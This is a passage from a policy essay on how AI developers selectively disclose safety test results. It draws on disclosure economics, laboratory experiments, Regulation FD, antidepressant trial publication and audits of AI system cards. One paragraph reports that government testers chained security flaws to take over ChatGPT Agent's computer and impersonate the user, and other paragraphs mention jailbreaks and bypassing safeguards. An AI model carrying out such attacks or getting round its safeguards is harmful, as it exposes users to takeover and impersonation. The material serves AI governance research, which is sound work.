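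In their model, a company has an imprecise figure for its future cash flow. Any investor who sees the figure can trade on it, and investors who have paid for expertise can also estimate how far off it is. The company can publish the figure, give it to anyone who pays for access, or restrict it to experts.

Investors decide whether expertise is worth its cost, so briefing only experts encourages more investors to become experts by giving them exclusive access. If access is cheap enough, the experts' extra insight outweighs the smaller audience, and the share price becomes more informative than it would be if the figure were published. If access is too expensive, publishing is better. Publishing would also always be better if the number of experts were fixed, because more people would trade on the figure. Selling access to everybody is never the best of the three options.

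Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that companies should publish information that takes no expertise to interpret, and could share material that is harder to interpret privately with experts. Many AI test results are hard to interpret, so this supports giving evaluators confidential access. An organisation is more likely to hire biologists or hackers if it will have exclusive access to evidence.

But the public in this model benefits from experts only because the experts trade. An expert who learns that the company's figure is too high sells shares, and the price falls. Anyone can see the new price, so the expert's private knowledge becomes partly public without an announcement. An evaluator who finds that an AI system fails its safety tests has no comparable way to reveal this. If the evaluator has agreed to stay silent, the public may learn nothing. Outsiders could infer something if the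 evaluator resigned or refused to endorse a system card, but not which test failed or how badly.

The lack of a price also limits the lessons for AI policy from *Good disclosure, bad disclosure*, in which Goldstein and Yang (2019) warn that publishing more can leave decision makers knowing less. In their model, a bank deciding whether to lend to a firm learns from the firm's share price, which combines the private knowledge of many traders. The firm's success depends on the quality of its products, which the bank already understands well, and on its competition, which the bank understands less well.

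If somebody publishes a report on the competition, the bank learns from it directly. But traders then rely more on the report and less on their own knowledge of the competition, so the bank learns less about it from the price. Where the market is very good at pooling what traders know, this loss can exceed the gain, and the bank ends up worse informed. If the report is on product quality instead, traders no longer need their own opinions about quality. Their trades then mostly reflect what they know about the competition, which is what the bank wanted to learn about, so the bank learns more from the price.

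A developer can crowd out outside knowledge in this way only if outsiders have some and a price combines it. Outsiders know little about an unreleased model's test results. Users of a released model have scattered knowledge of how it fails, but no price combines it. If a developer published its jailbreak results, some outside testers might switch to other subjects, but those who continued could publish their own figures alongside the developer's. Goldstein and Yang's warning is therefore a weak argument for keeping AI test results secret.

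### Certifiers whom the seller pays

Certifiers make announcements, but they choose how much to reveal. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) studies a seller who knows its product's quality and a monopoly certifier that can discover it. The certifier sets a fee and decides in advance what it will reveal. Its best policy is to reveal only whether the product meets a minimal standard.

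The certifier can charge for revealing so little because buyers can see which sellers refused the test and assume the worst about them. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the certifier only announces that it has tested a product. If every seller takes the test, buyers pay ½, the average quality, for a tested product and nothing for an untested one. The certifier can therefore charge a fee of almost ½, and even the worst seller will pay it.

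If the certifier published exact scores instead, bad sellers would not get tested, and buyers would value untested products at their average quality. The most profitable fee would be 0.25, which only the better half of sellers would pay. The certifier would earn an average of 0.125 per seller, a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing.

An outside evaluation of an AI model could become a badge of this kind. If readers distrust any model without an outside evaluation, a developer gains from naming an evaluator in its system card even if the evaluator reveals almost nothing. Lizzeri assumes that the certifier cares only about its fees, which may not be true of a government institute. He also finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. Competition may work less well for AI, because an evaluator competing for access to unreleased models has to please the developer.

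In Lizzeri's model, buyers know who took the test. Haghpanah and colleagues' 2020 model covers hidden testing, in which buyers cannot tell an untested product from one with a bad score. The seller in that model starts out knowing no more than the buyers do. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives an example of how a certifier can profit from hidden testing.

A landowner and her buyers think there is a 75% chance that her plot is stable enough for a house. A stable plot is worth 1 and an unstable one is worth 0, so buyers offer 0.75. An engineer offers to sell her a report that would show whether the plot is stable. If buyers do not expect her to buy it, she can buy it secretly and show it only if it is good. She then gains 0.25 three times out of four, so she will buy the report at any price below 3/16. Buyers realise this and start to treat silence as a sign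 of a bad report. On average the plot still sells for 0.75, and the landowner has lost the engineer's fee. She would have been better off if she could have proved that she had no report.

If a good finding on either sinkholes or how firmly packed the ground is would be enough to make the plot safe, the engineer can make more by selling a separate report on each. Pricing each report just below 1/8 guarantees the engineer about 1/4 in total, instead of 3/16. The landowner buys both and shows a good one if she has it. Buyers still learn the truth because, unlike most readers of a system card, they know which reports were on offer, so if she doesn't show a good one, they can infer that neither was good.

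A certifier may have a commercial reason to keep buyers unsure whether evidence exists. According to Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel's literature review, Asseyer and Weksler found in 2024 that a profit-maximizing certifier produces the kind of evidence Dye assumed.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) show in *Coarse Grades* that even a certifier who wants to inform the public as fully as possible may prefer a few broad grades to exact scores, because broad grades attract middling sellers who would not volunteer for an exact score. Vague certificates are therefore not always a sign of greed or concealment.

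Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that certification costs the seller 0.4. If the certificate gives an exact score, only sellers above 0.8 apply, and buyers cannot tell the other 80% apart. If it shows only whether a product reached a pass mark of 0.5, certified products average 0.75 and the rest average 0.25. Passing is then worth 0.5 to the seller, more than the 0.4 it costs, so everyone who can pass applies. The average squared error in buyers' estimates is about half what it was under exact scores.

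Harbaugh and Rasmusen find this pattern in energy labels for American appliances. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances, gives exact energy use and expected cost. They note that certifiers who award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential.

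By this reasoning, a voluntary scheme for AI models might need broad grades to attract developers with mediocre results, whereas a compulsory one could require exact figures. Developers already use broad grades, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, but they grade their own models, while Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that somebody else does the grading.

Sellers may also try to bribe or pressure a certifier. They have little reason to do so under Lizzeri's policy, because a certifier who reveals almost nothing has no favourable verdict to sell. But *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers can invest in better quality, the certifier must reveal something to reward that investment. It also finds that noisy disclosure can sometimes keep the certifier honest, by making honest certification more attractive to good producers. An AI evaluator that depends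 on a developer for future access faces similar pressure, even if no money changes hands.

### Evidence that passes through many hands

The theory so far places a single intermediary between the firm and the public. Inside a company, however, a test result passes through several people, any of whom can leave something out. In *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, Antić and Pei (2026) model an endless chain of people who pass evidence on.

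In Antić and Pei's model, each person sees one new piece of evidence about a fixed fact, such as whether effort pays off. With some probability, they also receive what the previous person passed on. They then decide how hard to work and which evidence to pass to the next person, and they can hide evidence but not forge it. Each person benefits from the next person's effort, so they want that person to be optimistic. For example, managers tell new workers stories about how hard work pays off, some from their own experience and some from their former managers.

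Antić and Pei find that as the chance of a message getting through approaches certainty, people pass on only the most favourable kind of evidence and conceal everything else. Their model has many possible outcomes, and this result covers those that meet either of two plausible conditions: better evidence makes the recipient more optimistic, or people pass on all evidence above some threshold. In Dye's model, by contrast, a sender who is more likely to have evidence hides less of it.

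Each good result suggests that there are hidden bad ones. Suppose a model is either safe or dangerous. A safe model produces a very good result 30% of the time, a mildly good one 30% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. For a dangerous model, the figures are 10%, 20% and 70%. A safe model is 1.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce a mildly good result, so that result is encouraging on its own.

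Now suppose people pass on both kinds of good result and drop the bad ones. The recipient knows that between any two good results there may have been a run of bad ones, and that such runs tend to be longer if the model is dangerous. If δ is the chance that a message gets through, one more mildly good result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by

1.5 × (1 − 0.7δ) / (1 − 0.4δ)

When half of messages get through, this figure is 1.22, so the mildly good result helps. When 90% get through, it is 0.87, and the result does more harm than good because the evidence goes back further and the hidden runs are longer. Above about 77%, people stop passing on mildly good results.

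Antić and Pei's model of a chain fits a company better than it fits an outside evaluator, who may not want to make anybody optimistic. In the model, recipients cannot see how many pieces of evidence each person started with. They would not have to guess this number if everybody along the chain could read a log that recorded every test when it was run. Better communication between teams would not have the same effect if each team could still choose what to pass on.

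### Warnings between rival developers

A developer may also share its results privately with a competitor. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two competing AI labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

A lab in a race may gain if its rival slows down, so unlike a developer writing a system card, it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The rival knows this and may dismiss even a true warning as manipulation.

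A warning is weaker evidence if the sender may have selected it from several runs. The test from the earlier section on hidden runs flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and half of all models are dangerous. Suppose a lab uses this test to check a method that it and a rival both plan to adopt, and sends the rival a single flagged run. If the rival knows that the lab ran the test once, it should put the chance of danger at 86%. If it suspects that the lab ran the test four times and sent the most alarming run, it should put the chance at 74%, because four runs on a safe method would produce at least one flag 34% of the time.

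The paper finds that selective disclosure meant to amplify a warning can undermine trust in shared evidence, and that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it. An outside evaluator with access to both labs might help by verifying warnings for them. Confidential access would then be useful even if the public never saw the evidence.

But trust may not be enough to make the labs act. The paper also describes a "hysteresis trap", in which each lab fears losing its place in the race and so sets too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce a joint response.

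## Experiments and past disclosure rules in other fields

Unraveling works only if readers treat silence as bad news, and theory alone cannot show how many do. Economists have measured this in laboratory games, where the experimenter knows what every sender is hiding. The evidence from stock markets and drug trials is messier, but it comes from real companies with a lot to lose and governments that tried to make them disclose more.

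### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game. A sender has private information and can either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and a receiver has to guess what it is. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting, so senders benefited from hiding bad news.

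*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) built on this design. In its basic game, the secret is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender earns more if the receiver guesses high, and the receiver earns more for an accurate guess. By the unraveling argument, senders should reveal everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers should respond to silence by guessing 1. In the laboratory, senders revealed only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s, and 57.2% of all numbers. Receivers responded as if silence were uninformative, guessing close to 3, the average of the five numbers.

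If each number came up equally often, then at these rates 78% of the hidden numbers were 1s or 2s. The average hidden number was probably a little under 2, so receivers' guesses about hidden numbers were about one point too high on a five-point scale. Behaviour in this game was close to the extreme case in the earlier example with trusting readers, where every reader takes silence to mean an average model and the worst half of developers stay silent.

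Farina and Leccese then gave senders two numbers and let them reveal both, one or neither. A receiver who sees a 4 next to a blank has good reason to think the hidden number is low, and in theory it can only be a 1. Senders revealed 33.4% of the 1s and 2s, about twice the earlier share, because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of a blank. But receivers were no more suspicious than before and still guessed about 3 for a hidden number.

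A system card is more like the second game, since it covers many subjects and readers can compare those it reports in full with those it leaves out. Developers may publish some bad results because they expect critics to notice gaps, even if most readers would not. The gaps probably inform few people, which strengthens the case for listing every test.

Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they had no repeated feedback. In a version with feedback, the departure from theory tended to disappear as players learned, according to Farina and Leccese, who cite two older experiments with the same pattern. They also cite a study of the streetcar industry in the 1890s, where learning increased disclosure. Readers of system cards get very little feedback. They find out what a missing result would have shown only if somebody leaks it or something goes wrong, and by then the developer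 may have replaced the model. The version without feedback is therefore probably the better guide to AI disclosure.

Trusting readers are only part of the reason unraveling is incomplete. Farina and Leccese describe an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) in which unraveling was still incomplete even though the receiver was a computer and so could not be naive. They also cite two experiments that allowed for senders who have no information, as in Dye's model, and the players behaved broadly as that model predicts.

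### When the sender can choose what to show

Senders in these games had only one or two numbers to reveal, while a developer may pick from dozens of test runs. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied this kind of selection in the laboratory with a version of Milgrom's model. The sender knows the true state and has N pieces of imperfect evidence about it. She can show the receiver up to K pieces and cannot forge any, and both players know N and K. The experiment set K at 1 or 3, and N at K, 10 or 50, for six versions of the game.

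Suppose a weak model passes a safety test in 20% of runs and a strong one in 60%, and the system card has room for three runs. The table gives the chance that a developer has at least three passes to show.

| Runs made (N) | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 22% |
| 10 | 32% | 99% |
| 50 | 99.9% | almost 100% |

With 10 runs, three passes are useful evidence, because nearly every developer of a strong model can show them and most developers of weak models cannot. With 50 runs, almost anybody can show three passes, so they are worthless as evidence. Farina and colleagues prove the same effect in their model. Giving the sender more evidence may at first help the receiver, but if K stays fixed, what the receiver can learn eventually falls to zero.

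The players mostly behaved as the theory predicts. As N grew, senders showed more favourable evidence and receivers became more sceptical, but receivers still guessed too high in all six versions. Their guesses were fairly accurate when nobody had selected the evidence. Their errors were larger when senders had hidden or picked evidence, and were similar in size in both cases. Picking caused more error overall because it was far more common. Senders often hid bad evidence when N equalled K, but when they had plenty to choose from, they rarely needed to leave a space blank.

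Disclosure rules can fail to prevent selective reporting. Farina and colleagues consider a rule that makes senders show a fixed number of results. They find that it has little effect when senders have many results to choose from, because senders already show that number and pick their best. A law that required AI developers to publish a jailbreak test, but let them choose which one, would have the same weakness.

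A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", did not behave as the theory predicts. When the true state was poor, they withheld their most favourable evidence, although it was genuine and would have raised the receiver's guess. Because of them, senders as a group conveyed more information than the theory predicts. A rule forcing senders to show everything would remove a useful signal, and in simulations such a rule had mixed effects even when N equalled K. The AI equivalent would be an internal evaluator who leaves out a clean run because she does not believe it. But managers and editors also shape a system card, so one scrupulous person may not determine its contents.

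The experimenters told players the value of N so that wrong beliefs about it could not explain the results. Readers of a system card usually don't know this number, so they may be even less able to correct for selection than the players were. But regulators and specialist journalists have more time and experience than people in a short game.

### Regulation FD: no private briefings before the public

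Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD, took effect in the United States on 23 October 2000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, introduced it to stop listed companies from briefing favoured analysts and investors before everyone else. A company that tells market professionals something material, meaning important to an investor's decision, must tell the public at the same time. A company can also comply by telling nobody.

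The rule exempts people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, and anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. This makes sense in a stock market because they are not supposed to trade on what they learn, so other investors do not lose money to them. An AI evaluator under a confidentiality agreement is in a similar position, but a promise not to trade does little for people affected by a dangerous model, who need to know about the danger.

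American lawyers and economists argued about private briefings for decades before the rule. *A Theoretical Basis for Selective Disclosure Regulation* (North, 2009) reviews the debate. Supporters of briefings argued that analysts need early information as a reward for their research, since no client will pay for something the analyst must publish first. Some added that analysts filter a company's claims and make them more credible and easier to understand.

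Critics replied that the profit from knowing information first has no fixed relation to the information's value to society. They also argued that any gain in the accuracy of share prices lasts only hours or days, because the information usually becomes public soon after the trading. A company can reward analysts who write favourable reports and exclude those who criticise it. North concludes that companies should give everyone the same access, since they can now publish cheaply, and that analysts should compete on skill.

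The criticism about favouritism applies to AI with little change, since outside evaluators also depend on the company for access. The argument about timing applies less well, because a confidential test result may stay private for months or permanently, so an evaluator's early access can matter far more than an analyst's head start of a few days. North's argument for equal access also relies on publication being harmless, which is not true of a working jailbreak.

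Before the rule, about 45% of the companies in a study by Bushee, Matsumoto and Miller (2003) held closed conference calls, although webcasts had made it easy to let everyone listen, as Jorgensen and colleagues note. Investors with private access still had an advantage after the rule. In later studies that Jorgensen and colleagues list, Solomon and Soltes (2015) found that investors made better-informed trades after private meetings with managers, and Bushee, Gerakos and Lee (2018) used corporate jet flights to identify private meetings and found that investors who took part had an advantage over those who did not. Another study found that some investors benefited from invitation-only conferences.

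One reason is that the rule covers only material information. A company may still give an analyst a minor fact that completes what the SEC calls a "mosaic", even if the whole picture is material. The SEC did not clearly define what counts as immaterial. Jorgensen and colleagues also cite research suggesting that private communication may have increased recently because the rule is hard to enforce. An AI rule that required developers to publish only "significant" results would face a similar problem. Outsiders would also find violations harder to detect, because no share price moves after a developer meets an evaluator.

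These studies show that private access remained valuable, but they don't show whether the public learned more after 2000 than before. Jorgensen and colleagues' argument about expertise suggests that the answer may depend on when it is measured. Just after a ban on private briefings, investors still have their expertise and more people receive the company's information, so prices may become more informative. Later, as some investors give up their expertise, the gain may shrink or reverse. A study of the first year could find a benefit and a study of the first decade a loss, and both could be correct. This prediction comes from Jorgensen and colleagues' model, which they did not test on data. Studies of any AI reporting law need the same caution about timing, because outside testing groups may take years to grow or shrink in response.

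### Drug trials: comparing journals with the regulator's files

Drug trials offer the most direct measurement of how unpublished results affect public knowledge, because the regulator holds results that the public never saw. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they plan to use in an application. They must fix their methods in advance, including the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the drug worked. Afterwards they report the results from those methods and submit the raw data so that the FDA's statisticians can check the analysis.

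In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files with the medical journals for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. Companies had tested these drugs in 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, the researchers got the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. They searched the journals for each trial and wrote to the manufacturers about trials they could not find.

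| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The questionable group includes trials that missed their primary outcome but had good results on several secondary ones. A doctor who read all the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of the 74 trials to be positive.

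All 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgement highlighted a positive result as if it were the primary outcome. Two mentioned the disappointing primary result less prominently, and nine omitted it. Readers could not have discovered the substitution from the article alone, because the fixed plan was in the FDA's files.

The drugs also seemed more effective in the journals than they were. Turner and colleagues calculated effect sizes, which are the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' scores vary. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's full data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. Even in the FDA's data, the drugs beat the placebo on average.

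Missing trials explain only part of the exaggeration. By the FDA's figures, the trials published in journals had an average effect of 0.37. Leaving out the other trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and how the journals reported the published trials accounts for the remaining 0.04. A law requiring companies to publish every trial would probably have left a good part of the problem in place unless it also held them to the outcomes they had chosen in advance.

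Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the articles or journal editors and reviewers had rejected them. An AI developer publishes its own system card, so rejection by a journal cannot explain why results are missing from it.

The FDA had the full results all along. The median approval date for the 12 drugs was August 1996, more than 11 years before the comparison appeared in January 2008. Doctors could in principle have requested the older reviews, but most presumably relied on journals. Giving a capable regulator the full results may have protected the approval decisions, but the doctors who prescribed the drugs still had biased information. Confidential disclosure of AI results to a government institute could leave the public misinformed in the same way, even if the institute did its job perfectly.

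Nobody can draw up a table like this for AI models. Turner and colleagues started from a list of published and unpublished trials, each with a primary outcome that the company could not change after seeing the data. Most AI tests have no such outcome, and no regulator holds a complete file of results. The 43-point gap between 94% and 51% shows how large a slant can become in a field where scientists write the papers and a regulator checks the data, but it does not estimate the slant in system cards.

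### What registration changed

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required companies to register most later-stage drug trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post results there for approved drugs. Registration lets outsiders know that a trial exists, and in Dye's model this knowledge makes them suspicious if the company doesn't disclose the results. Compulsory reporting goes further by letting outsiders see the results, so they don't have to guess them from the company's silence.

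A register can mislead people if they think it is complete. In January 2008, when the antidepressant study appeared, Medical News Today quoted Kay Dickersin, who directed the Center for Clinical Trials at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that companies and researchers were not registering or reporting many studies and that the average person had "no idea" that the website was not comprehensive. Readers who trust an incomplete list will take a missing entry to mean that nobody ran the trial, which helps whoever left it out. The law was only months old at the time, so her remark is weak evidence about how well companies complied later.

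Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for newer antidepressants. They counted a trial as transparently published if it appeared in print and its conclusion agreed with the FDA's. All 15 positive trials met this standard, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones did. In the 2008 study, 3 of the 36 trials that were not positive met it, so the transparent share of such trials seems to have risen from about 8% to 47%. They also found that newer trials were more transparent than older ones after adjusting for whether the results were positive.

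These numbers are small, and the study cannot show that registration caused the improvement. The publicity that followed the 2008 article may also have made companies and journals more careful. Even in the newer group, more than half of the negative trials were either missing from the journals or published with a conclusion that differed from the FDA's. Registration would be harder for AI, because a drug trial takes months and involves patients and hospitals, whereas one engineer can run a model test in an afternoon and leave no trace outside the company.

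### Hiding results is one of several methods

A company can also keep the public uninformed without hiding a finished result. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to distinguish four kinds of practice:

- **Information generation:** influencing which research people do and how they do it.
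- **Information visibility:** controlling what the company shares, both internally and with outsiders.
- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how far people trust evidence of risk and how they interpret it.
- **Acknowledgment:** avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk.

The antidepressant study mainly measured whether trials were published, and 23 were not. The 11 articles that presented disappointing trials as positive also affected how doctors interpreted the evidence. Neither figure includes research that a company decided not to do. For AI, this missing research could matter most, because a developer that skips a test can truthfully report that it knows of no problem.

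Ezell and Bucknall list seven groups of remedies. Some, such as limits on confidentiality and protection for whistleblowers, would bring existing results into the open. Others, including compulsory experiments, risk assessments by outsiders and better scientific oversight, would affect whether anyone looks for a risk at all. The last two groups are changes to liability and immunity rules, and wider legal privileges. These two may conflict, because a company that can keep some findings out of court has less to fear from testing its own product, but injured people may have less evidence to use against it.

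The industrial precedents also differ from AI in what outsiders can find out for themselves. Doctors could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, and chemists can test a river downstream of a factory. Users and independent testers can likewise test a released AI model, but not one that runs only inside the company that developed it.

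## Studies of what published AI reports contain and omit

For AI tests, outsiders have no equivalent of the FDA's files, so most studies of AI reporting rely only on published documents. Researchers typically list what a good report should contain and check how much of it each developer provides.

### Chemical and biological tests

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its items include how many questions a test had, who or what graded the answers, and how human experts did on the same questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers independently scored most of the tests against the checklist,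 and all three then settled any disagreements. They sent their scores to the companies for comment.

At least one card partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met 8 of them. The cards met fewer criteria for individual tests. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 card met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and the Gemini card met 5 of 19 for its best.

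None of the cards met the other seven criteria. For example, no card gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or a description of the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without that description, readers cannot tell whether the developer would have called the model safe regardless of its score.

Missing context can also change the meaning of an accurate score. The Gemini card compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest. This comparison is more worrying than the card's, though it is imperfect because one of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test.

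The o3 system card reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single answer, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version that required picking every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the card missed an improvement. This was probably not deliberate, since SecureBio published its recommended method after the card came out.

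The results reflect the industry's better reporting, because these three cards were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no card for their main model, or had published too little about these tests to be scored.

### Before and after safeguards

A developer can report what dangerous knowledge a model has without reporting how often the model shares it, or the reverse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that readers need test results from both before and after safeguards are added. Testing a helpful-only version, without safeguards, estimates what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model. Testing with safeguards shows how often the released version complies with dangerous requests.

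The researchers, who work at the safety organisation FAR.AI, illustrated the point with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost never refused them. They then rewrote the questions as open-ended requests like those a would-be attacker might make, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

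| Model | Correct answers to the chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Readers need both knowledge scores and compliance rates to compare the models' risks. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge scores, but GPT-4o complied with several times as many dangerous requests. o1 complied about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it is much more knowledgeable and so would be more useful to anyone who got past its safeguards.

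Between 10% and 15% of 39 requests is only four to six, so small differences among the three more cautious models mean little. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary for general readers, the FAR.AI team sorts the models using limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and stresses that it chose both arbitrarily.

In early 2025, few developers published evaluation results from both before and after safeguards were applied. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had done so in detail for o1. Anthropic reported on the dangerous knowledge of a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not define "low-refusal" or give results after safeguards. Google reported only on results after safeguards for Gemini 1.5, stating that refusals had become more frequent but not giving a rate. Meta published one sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1,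 and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 model.

Bowen and colleagues accept that a developer can support a decision to release a model by showing either that it lacks dangerous knowledge or that it reliably refuses harmful requests. If a model knows nothing dangerous, it hardly matters whether it refuses, and if it reliably refuses, its knowledge stays out of reach. They argue that the other result still matters for later decisions, because safeguards that fail on a harmless model may also fail on its more capable successor. Producing a version without safeguards just for testing also creates something worth stealing, but they think developers can manage this risk with tight security.

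Their argument assumes honest testing. Selective disclosure is another reason to ask for both numbers, because a developer that reports only one can choose whichever looks better.

### Social impacts and safety frameworks

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind training data and content moderation.

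Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and they reported less on bias and environmental impact over time. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but they cannot find out where a developer got its training data or how it trained the model unless the developer tells them. Developers said in interviews that they often gave disclosing this information low priority unless customers or regulators wanted it.

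Developers may be reporting less on bias because outsiders now test for it. This explanation fits the decline in reporting on environmental impact less well, because outsiders depend on developers for information about training. Commercial priorities could explain both declines, as the interviews suggest. The study does not cover weapons or hacking. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute from their figures because most of that work concerns other risks.

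Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the commitments in these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment on each criterion from among the twelve frameworks would score 54%.

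The risk governance score covers transparency as well as audits, board oversight and decision-making. The median score was 20%, but companies could raise it to 75% by adopting the best commitments their peers have already made.

The frameworks also affect how much readers can learn from a published test result. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. A system card may therefore give an exact score and still leave readers unable to tell whether the company has crossed its own threshold. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Readers who do not keep old versions may never notice such undisclosed changes, which *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure.

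These scores cover only written promises. A company may publish more than a vague framework requires or fail to follow a strict one.

### Whether reporting has improved

The 2026 audits found large gaps, but they covered other kinds of model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, all of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 of the cards had some safety-specific content. Much of this content was general warnings that a model might produce harmful text, with no account of how anyone had tested the model or when its safeguards failed.

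Chae and colleagues found that popular models were no better documented than obscure ones. The amount of safety information depended mainly on which company had made the model, so user demand does not seem to push developers to disclose more. The study measured documentation largely by counting safety-related words, which shows that a model card mentions a subject but not that the information is useful.

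*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) includes a smaller audit of 14 widely used image and video generators. Of those with cards, only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections specifically on child safety and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators covering the whole process of building and supplying a model. It checks risk evaluations only in aggregate, as Reuel and colleagues point out, so a developer could score well without describing any single test properly. Its 2025 edition also predates the cards for Opus 5 and Astra.

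The information developers now volunteer is the better evidence of improvement. It includes the sections on internal deployment in OpenAI's recent system cards and the unflattering findings about Opus 5.5 and Astra described earlier.

An earlier example of this openness is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which disclosed that testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. By combining these flaws with another kind of attack, the testers could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI presented this as an example of outside testing making its products safer, which fits the theoretical prediction that firms report bad news more readily once they have a remedy to announce.

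The largest developers disclose some bad news and cover some new subjects, but reporting on social impacts has declined in places, and many smaller developers give almost no usable detail. It is still unclear whether the leading companies now describe individual tests better than they did in spring 2025. Scoring their 2026 cards with STREAM would answer this directly.

### Results that leave no gap

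Researchers with a checklist can assess only the tests that a card mentions. A card could meet every STREAM criterion for the five biological tests it describes and still leave out two others with worse results.

A gap in a card is also ambiguous, because the developer may never have run the test or may have a safeguard that it didn't describe. According to the audit of image generators, missing documentation is not proof of missing protection. A low checklist score is therefore evidence of poor reporting, but only weak evidence that a company is hiding something.

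Interviews like those by Reuel and colleagues can uncover some of what the documents omit, but only what staff are willing to share. The best evidence of unpublished results comes from a case in which the developers ran their tests on someone else's website.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. A high rank brings a developer a lot of publicity.

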